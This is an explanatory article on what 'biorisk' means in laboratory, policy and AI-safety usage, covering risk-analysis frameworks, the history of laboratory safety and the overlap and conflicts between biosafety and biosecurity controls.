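# Biorisk: what the term covers, how it is assessed, and how it differs from biosafety

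## Biological agents, hazards and the three origins of harm

Biorisk is the likelihood and consequences of an event in which biological material is the source of harm, whether accidental or deliberate. Examples include a technician catching tuberculosis from a culture and a thief taking a dangerous strain from a freezer. Biosafety practices reduce the risk of unintentional exposure and release, while biosecurity practices reduce the risk of loss, theft, misuse, diversion and intentional release. Laboratories developed these terms, and AI developers have since adopted them to describe what a model might help a malicious person do. The terms have fairly exact meanings, though the bodies that define them do not always agree.

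### Agents, toxins and pathogens

A biological agent is a microorganism, virus or similar entity, natural or engineered, that can cause infection, allergy, toxicity or other harm in people, animals or plants. Mould on a damp bathroom wall is a biological agent because its spores make some people wheeze, although it rarely infects anyone. This definition is close to the one in *Biorisk management for laboratories and other related organisations* (2019), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for places that handle hazardous biological material. The standard counts bacteria, fungi, viruses and parasites as biological agents if they can replicate or transfer genetic material. A separate note adds prions, the misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease, which have no genes.

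A pathogen is a biological agent that can cause disease, such as norovirus. Few people would call bathroom mould a pathogen.

A toxin is a poison that a living organism produces. If a cook leaves meat out on a summer afternoon, bacteria can multiply in it and produce a toxin. Reheating the meat may kill the bacteria without destroying the toxin.

Definitions of "biological agent" differ on whether toxins are included. WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) includes them, while ISO defines them separately because a toxin cannot multiply. ISO's distinction is worth keeping because a quantity of toxin can harm only the people it reaches, whereas a contagious virus can spread from the first person infected to thousands who were never near the source. Toxins fall within biorisk under either definition, since ISO defines biorisk using the wider term "biological material", which covers agents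 and their harmful products, including toxins and allergens.

The terms exposure and release describe how harm starts. Exposure is an event in which a person comes into contact with a biological agent, or close enough to it for infection or other harm to be possible. Sitting beside a coughing passenger on a bus is exposure, even if no illness follows. WHO lists the usual routes as breathing in, swallowing, a wound through the skin, and absorption. Release is the escape of biological material from the place that was holding it, by accident or on purpose. WHO uses this term often but does not define it in its glossary. An everyday example is a cracked sewer pipe that leaks gut bacteria into a stream. Either event can happen without the other. A researcher who pricks a finger inside a sealed laboratory has been exposed even though nothing has escaped, and the sewer leak causes no exposure if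 nobody drinks from or wades in the stream.

### From hazard to risk

A hazard is a source or situation that can cause harm, regardless of how likely that harm is. Risk combines the likelihood of an incident with the severity of the harm it would cause. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) provides the usual illustration, a vial of blood that contains Ebola virus. The vial is a hazard because Ebola kills a large share of the people it infects. The risk is small while the vial is shut in a freezer that nobody opens, because there is almost no chance of infection. It becomes considerable when a tired technician handles the same vial with a needle, even though the hazard is unchanged.

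By WHO's own definition, the vial poses a risk as soon as somebody might come into contact with the blood. WHO therefore overstates the point slightly when it writes that the vial poses no risk to staff until they come into contact with it. The manual's glossary is more carefully worded and says that a hazard becomes a risk once one considers the likelihood and consequences of its causing harm.

The same distinction is at the centre of a paper from the early years of formal risk analysis, much of which grew up around nuclear power. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, compare crossing the ocean in a rowboat with crossing it on the liner Queen Elizabeth. The ocean is the hazard in both cases and the ship is the safeguard. They write this as

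risk = hazard / safeguards

which is more of a reminder than something to calculate with. It does carry the point that further safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero. Knowledge also belongs among the safeguards: a driver who knows about the hole around the corner runs less risk than one who does not. It follows that risk depends on who is doing the looking. Kaplan and Garrick mention a man in Los Angeles whose enemies had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. Had anyone asked him whether it was risky to reach in for his letters, he would have said no.

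### Risk as a set of scenarios

Many people turn "a combination of likelihood and severity" into a multiplication, probability times consequence. Kaplan and Garrick think this misleading and prefer to say probability *and* consequence. For them a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer to the opening question is a scenario, and the risk is the whole list:

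R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ measures the damage. A footnote defines a hazard as the same list without the probabilities, {(sᵢ, xᵢ)}, so under this definition risk differs from hazard only by including how likely each scenario is.

An example with invented figures for one laboratory over one year shows why they object to multiplying. The scenarios are mutually exclusive and run from mildest to worst.

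| Scenario | Probability | People infected | Probability of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker is infected and nobody else falls ill | 0.01 | 1 | 0.010501 |
| A worker is infected and passes the disease to two people at home | 0.0005 | 3 | 0.000501 |
| The disease spreads through the town | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.000001 |

Multiplying each probability by its damage and adding the results gives 0.0125 expected infections a year. A laboratory where the only possible accident is a single infection, with probability 0.0125, would have the same score. Residents of the town would not consider the two equally safe, because they would worry about the town-wide outbreak, which contributes only 8 per cent of the total. The right-hand column contains the detail lost in the sum. Plotting that column against the number infected gives what Kaplan and Garrick call the risk curve. They regard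 the curve itself as the risk and the expected value as only its average.

Kaplan and Garrick then draw a distinction that matters a good deal for biology, between frequency, which is how often a thing would happen over very many repetitions, and probability, which is a degree of belief. Nobody knows that the probability of the town-wide outbreak is one in a million, so they replace the single number pᵢ with a probability distribution over the possible frequencies, and the single curve with a family of curves. An analyst can then say that she is 90 per cent confident that outbreaks of a given size or larger occur no more often than a stated rate. For events that have happened rarely or never, this is more honest than giving a single figure.

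Kaplan and Garrick add a category, "other", for every scenario not yet on the list. This is their reply to the objection that the list is never complete and that the damage will come from a scenario nobody thought of. They estimate the category's frequency with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. The evidence is that nothing in this category has ever happened, since any event that had happened would already be on the list.

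This is a fair reply, but it helps little with rare catastrophes. If events occur at random at a constant rate, fifty years without one are still compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate of about one every seventeen years. Pooling the records of many laboratories narrows the range of compatible rates, provided that the laboratories are similar. The estimate also depends on the rate staying constant, and new techniques or new people with bad intentions can change it. Kaplan and Garrick hold that two rational people with identical information must arrive at the same risk, but in biology the information is often so thin that their answers depend heavily on what they believed beforehand.

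Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk is still used. A Hoover Institution paper on quantitative risk analysis cites them for the rule that an analyst must compute both the probability and the consequences of a failure. Laboratories mostly use WHO's shorter version, which is adequate for everyday work, where the scenarios are few and familiar. It is less suitable when most of the concern is about one very unlikely and very bad outcome.

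### Natural, accidental and deliberate

Biological harm has three origins. It is natural when an agent reaches people, animals or crops without a containment failure or human intent, as with zoonoses, infections that pass naturally between animals and humans. It is accidental when someone handling biological material unintentionally exposes a person to it or lets it escape. It is deliberate when someone uses or releases the material to cause harm.

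The origin of harm depends on the event rather than the agent, so the same agent can cause harm from any of the three origins. *Bacillus anthracis*, the bacterium that causes anthrax, survives in soil and infects grazing cattle. Laboratory workers have caught it from their own samples, and in 2001 someone deliberately sent it through the post. The illness may look the same to a doctor in all three cases, and the origin may be unknown at the start of an outbreak.

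The three origins of harm differ in how one would estimate their likelihood and reduce it. Natural outbreaks have a long historical record, and vaccination and surveillance help to prevent them. Accidents have patchy incident reports, and the remedies are training, equipment and better procedures. A deliberate release depends on a threat, meaning a person or group with both the intention and the ability to cause harm. Past frequencies are a poor guide to its likelihood because such a person can choose the time and place and look for whatever the defenders have overlooked.

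The natural origin also limits what laboratory security can achieve. WHO's safety manual points out that many of the agents that need protection also exist in nature. Even perfect locks on every freezer would not secure the agents found in places such as cattle pastures.

A note to ISO's definition of biorisk lists the events that may lead to harm, including unintentional exposure, accidental release, theft, misuse and intentional release. Natural outbreaks are not on the list, but people use them as a benchmark for how bad an accident or an attack could be.

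### How two professions arose

Laboratory safety developed in response to illness among laboratory workers. By about 1900, the medical literature already contained cases of typhoid, cholera, glanders and brucellosis caught in laboratories. Two American researchers, Sulkin and Pike, later did most of the systematic counting. They sent a questionnaire to 5,000 laboratories and in 1951 reported 1,342 infections, only a third of which had been published before. About 3 per cent of the patients had died. According to the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, four of their studies recorded a total of 4,079 infections and 168 deaths between 1930 and 1978.

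In the 1951 survey, only 16 per cent of the infections were traced to a documented accident, and the share was still below 20 per cent when Pike updated the count in 1976. In most of the other cases, investigators could establish only that the patient had worked with the agent. They suspected that workers had breathed in infectious droplets without noticing, but could not confirm it. If they were right, telling people to be careful would never be enough, and the work would need ventilated cabinets, controlled airflow and purpose-built rooms. The biosafety levels, the four grades of laboratory containment, developed from these measures.

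These surveys counted infections but not the number of people at work, so they can't give an infection rate, and they missed unreported cases. A few narrower studies did compare laboratory workers with other people. In Denmark, the staff of clinical chemistry laboratories had seven times as much hepatitis as the general population, and medical laboratory workers in England had five times the risk of tuberculosis. Infections seem to have rarely spread beyond laboratory staff. The US Centers for Disease Control, the federal public health agency, recorded 109 infections among its own laboratory staff between 1947 and 1973 and no further cases among their families or other contacts.

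The biosafety profession has roots in military biological warfare work. In April 1955 fourteen people from the US Army's three biological warfare establishments met at Camp Detrick in Maryland to compare notes on safety, and all of them needed a top secret clearance. The yearly conferences had open sessions from 1957, universities and hospitals joined in the following decade, and in 1984 the participants founded the American Biological Safety Association. WHO published the first edition of its biosafety manual in 1983. The first edition of CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL)* followed in 1984, and CDC describes the 6th edition as the cornerstone of biosafety practice in the United States.

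Laboratory security is a younger field than laboratory safety. Before 2001, the fourth edition of the American manual covered it in an appendix, mostly about keeping unauthorised people out of the building. The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 made it a field in its own right. Within weeks, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which made it a crime for certain classes of "restricted persons" to ship, possess or receive select agents, the pathogens and toxins that American law singles out for special control. WHO issued its first guidance on laboratory biosecurity in 2006, and the next edition of the American manual gave the principles of biosecurity a full section. Safety officers had long assessed whether workers were competent, but security officers now also had to assess whether they were trustworthy, and whether the laboratory's data and published results needed protection as well as the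 materials in its freezers.

Dual-use research is done for a beneficial purpose, but its results could also be used to cause harm. For example, a study of how a virus evades immunity helps vaccine designers and might also help an attacker. WHO's safety manual uses "dual-use research of concern" only for work that someone could directly misapply to create a significant threat. In its 2024 guidance, WHO prefers the name "high-consequence research", partly because such work can also do harm by accident.

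## What the word biorisk means, and its three uses

Since 2006, laboratory safety and security officers have had a shared word, "biorisk", for what can go wrong with the samples they both protect. That year, WHO's *Biorisk management* presented biorisk management as a new approach made up of biosafety, laboratory biosecurity and ethical responsibility. Laboratory infections had prompted the work. People caught SARS in laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, and in 2005 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states meet, adopted a resolution on laboratory biosafety.

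The guidance uses smallpox to show why accidents and theft should be considered together. The known stocks of the virus are held in two WHO centres under maximum containment. Its return would threaten the whole world whether it escaped by accident or was stolen, so WHO regularly assesses both sites for safety and security.

### How the definition changed

WHO's 2006 guidance defines biorisk as the probability that an adverse event, possibly leading to harm, will occur. The events are accidental infection, unauthorised access, loss, theft, misuse, diversion and intentional release. The definition leaves out how bad the event would be. If a brewery's yeast laboratory and an Ebola laboratory are equally likely to be burgled this year, they have the same biorisk from theft under this definition. WHO can't have meant this, because in the same guidance it tells laboratories to weigh deaths, illness,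 economic loss and public behaviour when they judge the consequences of a release.

Two years later, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published *Laboratory biorisk management standard* (2008), usually known as CWA 15793, which added the missing term, severity. It defined biorisk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, where the source of the harm is a biological agent or toxin. Under this definition, the yeast and the Ebola virus no longer have the same biorisk. CEN took the wording from a general guide to safety standards and added the biological source.

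A CWA, or "CEN Workshop Agreement", is a voluntary text that interested parties draft by consensus. This one sets out a management system rather than a list of equipment rules. An organisation writes a policy, assesses its risks, puts controls in place, checks them, corrects what has failed, and then repeats the cycle. The agreement doesn't use biosafety levels, although a laboratory can use them alongside it.

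KANBrief (2009), a German newsletter on occupational safety and standards, objected that the agreement contained safety requirements already covered by European or national law, and doubted whether a workshop agreement was a suitable form for such matters. The second objection had some force, since CEN itself holds that a workshop agreement is not an official standard. The participants made no technical changes when they renewed the text in CEN's *Laboratory biorisk management* (2011). At the request of CEN's national members, they only replaced the word "standard" with "CWA" or "Agreement" and removed it from the title.

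The agreement is also inconsistent about the source of harm. Its definition identifies the source as the agent or toxin, but a note beneath says it may be an exposure, a release or a theft. A careful risk assessment needs both the agent or toxin and the event, but in different places.

ISO based its 2019 standard, ISO 35001, on the agreement and cleared this up. Clause 3.17 keeps likelihood and consequences, identifies biological material as the source of harm, and defines biorisk as an "effect of uncertainty". The note to the clause now treats exposure, release, theft and the rest as events that lead to the harm. The phrase "effect of uncertainty" comes from ISO's general risk vocabulary, where an effect can be good or bad. It adds little here because the clause covers only harm.

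The change from "agent or toxin" to "biological material" matters more in practice, because ISO counts anything that may contain an agent. A tube of blood from a feverish traveller therefore falls under the standard before anyone knows what is in it. The standard is not meant for laboratories that test food or animal feed for microbes and toxins, or for the risks of growing genetically modified crops.

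WHO then extended the word beyond the laboratory. Its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) defines biorisk as the probability that an event caused by accidents, or by inadvertent or deliberate misuse of the life sciences, will harm people, animals, plants or the environment. This definition treats the life sciences as a whole, rather than biological material, as the source of harm. The foreword gives the example of neuroscience, where new findings could help to manipulate how people think, move or behave. An interrogator who abused a discovery about memory would create a biorisk under WHO's framework but not under ISO's standard, because the harm would not come from biological material.

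The framework bases biorisk management on biosafety, laboratory biosecurity and the oversight of dual-use research. Oversight replaces ethics, which was on the list in 2006, though ethical principles still fill a chapter. The readership has broadened along with the definition, and WHO has checklists for governments, funding bodies, publishers and private companies as well as laboratories. The glossary defines risk as probability combined with severity, but its definition of biorisk again omits severity and includes only probability.

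By 2024 WHO had changed its vocabulary. The title of its 2006 document began with "Biorisk management", but the replacement is called *Laboratory biosecurity guidance*. The new glossary has no entry for "biorisk". It does have one for "biological risk management", which WHO describes as an umbrella term for biosafety and laboratory biosecurity measures. The World Health Assembly used the same term that year in a resolution titled "Strengthening laboratory biological risk management", according to The Microbiologist.

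For a laboratory, the change is mostly in the name. "Biorisk management" in an ISO document and "biological risk management" in a recent WHO document are near synonyms. However, unlike the 2006 text, the 2024 guidance covers protecting technology and information as well as organisms. It also describes biosafety and biosecurity as a continuum, while the 2006 text called them complementary.

ISO has kept the short word "biorisk" in its *Implementation guidance for biorisk management for laboratories and other related organizations* (ISO/TS 7446), published in January 2026. The guidance adds no requirements to ISO 35001 and keeps that standard's definitions, but it adds some terms of its own. One is "insider threat", a person who uses authorised access to harm the organisation "wittingly or unwittingly". Including unwitting harm is hard to reconcile with ISO 35001, where a threat to biosecurity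 must involve intent to harm.

The definition of biorisk may change again. ISO marked its 2019 standard for revision in November 2025, and the working group first met on 20 March 2026. ABSA International, the biosafety association that grew out of the Camp Detrick conferences, is supporting the revision and expects the new edition by November 2028. The 2019 definition remains in force until the new edition is published. The scope ISO registered for the new edition opens with the same wording as the current scope.

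### The laboratory use

The documents above, except WHO's 2022 framework, use "biorisk" for what can go wrong in an organisation that handles biological material. Biosafety officers, laboratory directors, auditors and regulators use the word this way. Their work consists of inventories, training records, door locks, waste treatment and incident reports. Most of the events they deal with are small, though some require medical treatment.

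This use covers both accident and misuse, provided that they involve the organisation's material. Some writers also include both but apply the term to whole countries. Lentzos, Koblentz and Rodgers, in CTC Sentinel (2022), a terrorism journal from the US military academy at West Point, are concerned with the "accidental, reckless, or malicious misuse of biology". They think oversight of research is falling behind the science, and they call on governments to urgently overhaul biorisk management across the life sciences.

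### The policy use

People who study pandemics and other disasters usually use biorisk to mean any very large biological harm, whatever its origin. Think tanks, charities, health security researchers and some government offices use the word this way. They compare threats, estimate the cost of reducing them, and argue for treaties, vaccines and stockpiles.

The full expression is "global catastrophic biological risk". Schoch-Spana and colleagues proposed a working definition in 2017: events leading to "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that national governments, international bodies and the private sector could not control even together. *For the Good of the Globe*, a paper on the duties of states, adopts this definition. Its examples include natural pandemics, engineered pathogens, weapons programmes, drug resistance across many pathogens at once, and harmful results of editing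 human genomes.

This definition depends on what people are able to control. A disease that would have overwhelmed every government a century ago might be manageable with modern vaccines, so the same virus can be a catastrophic risk in one decade and not in another. Other definitions are based on damage. Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023), in *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a paper on dissuading states from developing biological weapons, set the threshold at severe damage to human civilisation, perhaps enough to endanger its long-term survival. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses the number of deaths instead. It arranges biological threats along a spectrum of incidents, events, disasters, crises, global catastrophes and extinction, and loosely sets a global catastrophe at 100 million deaths.

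COVID-19 shows that these tests can classify the same event differently. *For the Good of the Globe* puts excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 at around fifteen million, less than a sixth of the 100 million threshold, so the pandemic was not a global catastrophe by death toll. It is less clear whether it was one by the test of control, because governments coordinated poorly and the virus spread everywhere. Yassif and colleagues call the pandemic a warning shot. An estimate of the chance of a "global catastrophic biological event" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test the estimator had in mind, since an outbreak that killed thirty million people could count under one test and not under another.

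The term biorisk normally covers natural causes. *No Place to Hide?*, a paper on which regions might withstand a global disaster, uses it for natural pandemics, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. Some authors narrow the term. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* collects only events that people caused, and it lists laboratory accidents separately from weapons incidents because the two need different criteria for inclusion. It has to add "human-caused" to the term to exclude natural disease, which suggests that the term includes natural disease by default.

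WHO, like some think tanks, has used "biorisk" broadly. It once ran a programme called "biorisk reduction", whose *Biorisk Reduction* page, archived in 2009, included advice on treating and controlling viral haemorrhagic fevers and severe infections that come from animals. The programme covered people who caught such a fever in a village, far from any laboratory, so its use of "biorisk" was broader than WHO's own 2006 definition.

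### The AI-safety use

AI developers, safety researchers and the journalists who cover them mostly use "biorisk" more narrowly, to mean the chance that an AI system will help someone deliberately cause biological harm. Work on this risk involves describing who might attempt such harm, testing what models can contribute, and deciding which safeguards a model needs before release.

*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (2024) shows how the word shifted to this meaning. The title limits the paper to deliberate threats, but the abstract uses the phrase "increased biorisk" and cites a 2023 US executive order that required an assessment of how AI could increase biorisk. A safety officer who read only the abstract might expect the paper to discuss accidents.

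Similarly, the Center for AI Safety's *Biosecurity and AI* moves from the benefits of AI in medicine straight to bioterrorism and the deliberate release of a virus. One reason for this emphasis is that a chatbot answering questions from millions of strangers could reach someone with bad intentions whom no laboratory would have employed. But AI could also contribute to accidents, which the narrower meaning leaves out. For instance, a laboratory might follow a model's faulty instructions.

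### Seven cases

The table applies the three uses to seven cases. The needle-stick is a prick from a contaminated needle in a laboratory. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms, and some scientists fear that immune systems would not recognise them.

| Case | Laboratory use | Policy use | AI-safety use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural influenza pandemic | No, though patients' samples count once a laboratory has them | Yes, if large enough | No |
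| Needle-stick infection | Yes | No, unless it starts a very large outbreak | No |
| Stolen vial of a dangerous virus | Yes | Only if the virus could cause a disaster | Only if an AI system helped |
| Published genome sequence of a pathogen | Depends on the document | Only as a step towards a disaster | Only if an AI system helps somebody misuse it |
| Invasive insect | No, unless a laboratory keeps it as a carrier of disease | Only if the damage is enormous | No |
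| Mirror bacteria | Yes, once a laboratory holds them | Yes | Only if an AI system helps somebody misuse the science |
| Chatbot's answer to a dangerous question | Depends on the document | Only as a step towards a disaster | Yes |

None of the seven is a plain yes in every column.

The influenza pandemic is harder to exclude from the laboratory meaning of biorisk than it looks. It satisfies the main text of ISO's clause because it is an event with consequences and a likelihood, and biological material is the source of harm. The list of accidents and thefts in the note doesn't exclude it either, because the note only lists what harm *can* follow from. The standard's scope does exclude a pandemic that starts in wild ducks, because the standard applies to organisations that work with, store, transport or dispose of hazardous material.

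A genome sequence in a public database is information, not biological material, so under ISO's clause the source of harm would be whatever organism someone later made with its help. ISO does count information among the assets that security measures should protect, which covers an unpublished file on a laboratory's server but does little about a published one. WHO's 2022 framework also covers the published sequence, because its definition includes misuse of the life sciences and it gives publishers and editors a role in managing the risk. The chatbot's answer falls outside ISO's definition because it involves no biological material. It could come under WHO's framework if someone misused the biological knowledge in it.

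Farmers and customs officers use "biosecurity" to mean keeping foreign pests out of a country, a meaning that ISO and WHO's laboratory guidance both exclude. An invasive beetle that damages a forest is therefore not a laboratory biorisk, but mosquitoes kept in a laboratory to study malaria do count, because ISO includes insects that carry biological agents among biological materials.

ISO expressly counts synthetic organisms among biological agents, so its standard would apply to the first laboratory that held mirror bacteria, but not before then. A policy researcher would say that the time to act is before such a laboratory exists, and this seems right for an organism that might be impossible to recall once released. The standard covers how laboratories manage existing stocks, not whether anyone should create a new organism. That decision is up to the people who fund, review and regulate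 the research, and WHO's 2022 framework does address them.

### Whether one word helps

There is a good case for using a single word in a laboratory, because many controls serve both safety and security. A self-closing door contains contaminated air and also keeps out strangers, and a stand-by generator keeps both the ventilated cabinets and the alarms running. CEN's agreement allows one adviser to cover both areas, and the institution may call that person a biosafety officer, a biosecurity officer or a biorisk manager.

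A single adviser for both safety and security is most useful where the two aims conflict. Laboratories used to post the names of the agents inside on the door, which warned visitors and rescue crews but could also help a thief find them. WHO's manual later advised laboratories to post only the biosafety level and some names and telephone numbers. An adviser responsible for only one aim might have kept the old sign for safety's sake or removed it altogether for security's.

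There is also a practical argument for the broad policy use. Natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks traditionally have separate remedies, but *The vital importance of a web of prevention for effective biosafety* points out that investigators may never establish which kind they are facing. A joint study by WHO and China concluded in March 2021 that SARS-CoV-2 had probably reached people through an intermediate animal and that a laboratory incident was extremely unlikely, but people continued to dispute the virus's origin.

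Doctors have to treat patients even while the origin of an outbreak is disputed. Some protections also work whatever the origin. The Center for AI Safety, for example, recommends better ventilation in public spaces, even though it focuses on bioterrorism. People who fund ventilation or vaccine factories can reasonably group all large outbreaks together, but people trying to prevent outbreaks can't, because prevention depends on the origin.

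The three meanings of biorisk cause the most confusion in claims about quantity. Suppose a country's expected harm from biological events is 100 units a year: 90 from natural disease, 5 from accidents and 5 from deliberate attacks. A new AI model then doubles the expected harm from attacks. Three people can agree on these facts and still make different claims about biorisk, each correct under the speaker's meaning of the word. An AI researcher who counts only attacks can say that biorisk has doubled. A health minister who counts all three sources can say that it has risen by 5 per cent, from 100 units to 105. A university safety officer who counts only accidents can say that it has not changed.

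The minister's figure depends as much on the shares as on the wording. If attacks had initially made up 50 of the 100 units, the figure would have been 50 per cent. Nobody knows the real shares with any confidence, so converting a claim about AI-assisted attacks into one about biorisk in the broad sense requires an assumption about the shares, which people rarely state.

"AI bio is not one thing, and biorisk is not one thing," David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Even in its narrow use, the term "AI biorisk" can hide important differences. Most people who say "AI" mean a chatbot, according to Transformer, but other models work directly on protein or genome sequences. Helping a beginner is different from helping a trained virologist, and answering a question is different from producing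 a working organism. In Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026), Manheim notes that some parts of the work require physical checking, which AI cannot get around. The article adds that making a virus that attacks bacteria is still many steps behind making one that attacks people.

The narrow use can also be unhelpful to laboratory managers. *Towards Risk Analysis* presents a deliberately simple framework for evaluating biorisk, then discusses how it fails to give a biorisk manager anything to act on. This is plausible because a manager can move a freezer, change a lock or retrain a technician, but has no obvious response to a general warning that AI has increased risk. To act, the manager would need to know whether the concern is a thief who now knows which vial to take, a forged order for materials, or an employee who asks a chatbot for a shortcut.

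Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk as a list of scenarios makes claims about biorisk more specific, because it requires the speaker to say what could go wrong before putting a number on it. The claim "AI raises biorisk" is too vague to test. A researcher could design an experiment that bears on the claim "This model makes it more likely that a person without laboratory training could produce a dangerous agent," although it is still hard to test.

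## How biosafety differs from biosecurity

Biosafety deals with accidents involving biological material, and biosecurity deals mostly with what people might do with the material on purpose. ISO and WHO agree on this distinction but draw the boundaries in different places.

### Two pairs of definitions

The table gives the definitions in ISO's 2019 standard and WHO's 2024 guidance in shortened form.

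| | ISO | WHO |
|---|---|---|
| Biosafety consists of | Practices and controls | Containment principles, technologies and practices |
| Its aim | To reduce the risk of unintentional exposure to biological material or its unintentional release | To prevent unintentional exposure to biological agents or their inadvertent release |
| Biosecurity protects | Biological material | Biological material, technology and information, and the related equipment, methods, skills and data |
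| It guards against | Loss, theft, misuse, diversion and intentional release | Intentional or accidental unauthorised access, loss, theft, misuse, diversion, release and weaponisation |

The ISO and WHO definitions of biosafety are nearly the same, but ISO's concerns risk while WHO's concerns exposure and release. Vaccination makes a technician who breathes in the agent less likely to fall ill, but it doesn't prevent the exposure. On a strict reading, vaccinating staff is therefore biosafety under ISO's definition but not under WHO's, though laboratories don't apply the definitions that strictly.

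The definitions of biosecurity differ more. Suppose a cleaner walks by mistake through a door that someone forgot to lock, and leaves without touching anything. WHO's definition covers this because it includes accidental unauthorised access, but ISO's doesn't because none of the events on its list has happened. The definitions differ less on accidental loss, since ISO's list includes loss and doesn't require it to be intentional.

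WHO's definition of biosecurity also covers more than ISO's. It includes skills, and in practice protecting skills means protecting the people who have them. WHO advises laboratories to train staff to recognise social engineering, in which a stranger tricks someone into giving away information, and notes that people on sensitive projects may need anonymity. ISO's definition mentions only material, although its standard also has clauses on information security, personnel reliability and personal security.

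WHO's guidance is inconsistent about accidental release. The foreword puts it under biosafety. The chapter on risk assessment calls the accidental release of security-relevant material a biosecurity risk, then says in the same paragraph that laboratory biosecurity addresses risks other than accidental exposure or release. The glossary is ambiguous, because "intentional or accidental" could apply only to unauthorised access or also to the items listed after it. Treating accidental release as a biosafety matter is more useful, since the remedies, such as better seals and better training, are the same whether or not anyone would want to steal the material.

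### The slogan about germs

According to a popular slogan, biosafety protects people from germs and biosecurity protects germs from people. The slogan is easy to remember, and it holds for gloves, which are a biosafety measure, and locks, which are a biosecurity measure.

The part about biosecurity is misleading, however. Biosecurity also protects people, since laboratories lock up anthrax bacteria to keep thieves from harming anyone with them. The slogan fails completely when security requires a laboratory to destroy its germs. WHO's guidance has a section on the emergency destruction of high-consequence material, meaning material that could cause significant harm, and lists war and floods among the situations that make security incidents more likely. A laboratory in a city under attack might do best to destroy its most dangerous cultures.

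The slogan also leaves out toxins, which aren't germs, and the animals and plants that biosafety protects along with people. It doesn't cover the theft of a laptop with an unpublished genome on it. More accurately, biosafety prevents accidents with biological material, and biosecurity keeps the material and sensitive knowledge about it out of the wrong hands.

### One laboratory's controls

WHO illustrates the overlap with a diagram that has biosafety at one end, biosecurity at the other and shared elements in between. The table applies some of the diagram's entries to a hypothetical veterinary laboratory that diagnoses anthrax in cattle and keeps some of the cultures. It starts with controls that serve only safety and ends with those that serve only security.

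| Control | In this laboratory | Effect on accidents | Effect on theft and misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | Gloves, gown and mask | Keeps bacteria off the technician | None |
| Engineering controls | A ventilated cabinet | Keeps infectious droplets away from her face | None |
| Inventory control | A list of every culture | Shows what was in a broken vial | Shows that a vial is missing |
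| Access restriction | A door that opens with a card | Keeps out people who don't know the dangers | Keeps out thieves |
| Training and drills | Practice for a spill and for a missing vial | Staff clean up without infecting themselves | Staff raise the alarm sooner |
| Transfer and transport | Sealed packages and a tracked courier | Prevents leaks | Makes diversion harder to hide |
| Decontamination and waste | Pressurised steam before disposal | Kills the bacteria | Leaves less worth taking |
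| Information security | Passwords on the culture records | None | Hides what the laboratory holds |
| Personnel reliability | Background checks before hiring | Little | Makes it harder for a thief to get a job there |

The shared part of the diagram also includes risk assessment, programme management, accountability, and reporting and response. More than half of the entries are shared. Written procedures can also serve both safety and security. One procedure might cover how to handle a leaking tube, and WHO suggests another in which two employees remove material from the store together. The security end of the diagram also includes codes of conduct and the weighing of a project's risks against its benefits.

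The entries at the two ends belong less exclusively to one field than the diagram suggests. WHO's checks on personnel reliability cover drug and alcohol misuse, which can cause accidents even when the person means no harm. WHO's advice on weighing risks against benefits covers the consequences of both safety and security incidents. Information security also affects safety, because a cyberattack can reach a building's automation system as well as its files. Of the entries in the table, protective equipment probably comes closest to serving safety alone, because items such as gloves don't prevent theft.

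A control that serves both biosafety and biosecurity may also have to do more for one than for the other. Steam makes a culture safe once it has killed the bacteria, but WHO points out that DNA left on a device can still pose a biosecurity risk after the organism is dead. For security, the laboratory may therefore have to destroy equipment that is already safe, or even the labels on containers, before throwing them away.

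### Where safety and security conflict

Biosafety and biosecurity conflict most sharply in emergencies. If a fire alarm goes off in the veterinary laboratory, everyone needs to leave quickly and the fire crew needs to get in. Closed doors would be more secure, because an evacuation leaves the freezers unattended while strangers enter the building. If an intruder gets in, a lockdown may keep him from leaving with a culture but also trap staff inside with him, perhaps next to an open spill.

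WHO says that institutions need to decide for themselves when site security takes priority over containment, and that they should plan and coordinate these choices. It also recommends exercises with outside emergency and security services. This is sensible because conflicts that look insoluble during an alarm can often be resolved in advance. For example, doors can stay locked from the outside but open freely from the inside. A guard can watch the exits from the street, and staff can check the inventory before work resumes. Where no such arrangement exists, people's lives should come before securing the freezer, although that is harder to say when the freezer holds something that could start an epidemic.

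Biosafety and biosecurity can conflict over whether to publish accident reports. A report may help other laboratories avoid the same mistake, but it may also reveal what the laboratory holds and where its defences are weak. WHO notes that rules may forbid publication, depending on the type of incident. Laboratories can often publish the lesson without the details that would help a thief. For example, a report that a certain kind of seal fails after repeated heating is useful without the name of the laboratory or the strain. Leaving out such details works less well for unusual accidents in famous laboratories, which colleagues will recognise anyway.

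Security measures can also discourage people from reporting accidents. Safety officers want a technician who miscounts her vials to say so promptly, without fear of punishment. But WHO wants laboratories to investigate any discrepancy in the inventory of high-consequence material and report it to the authorities as a possible theft or loss. A technician who expects a visit from the police may quietly correct the list instead. WHO recommends both no-fault reporting and reports on colleagues who may pose a security risk. It warns that an employee with a grudge could use such reports against an innocent colleague, so it wants an investigation in which the accused can reply. The two kinds of reporting probably work best through separate channels, so that staff can admit mistakes without feeling like suspects.

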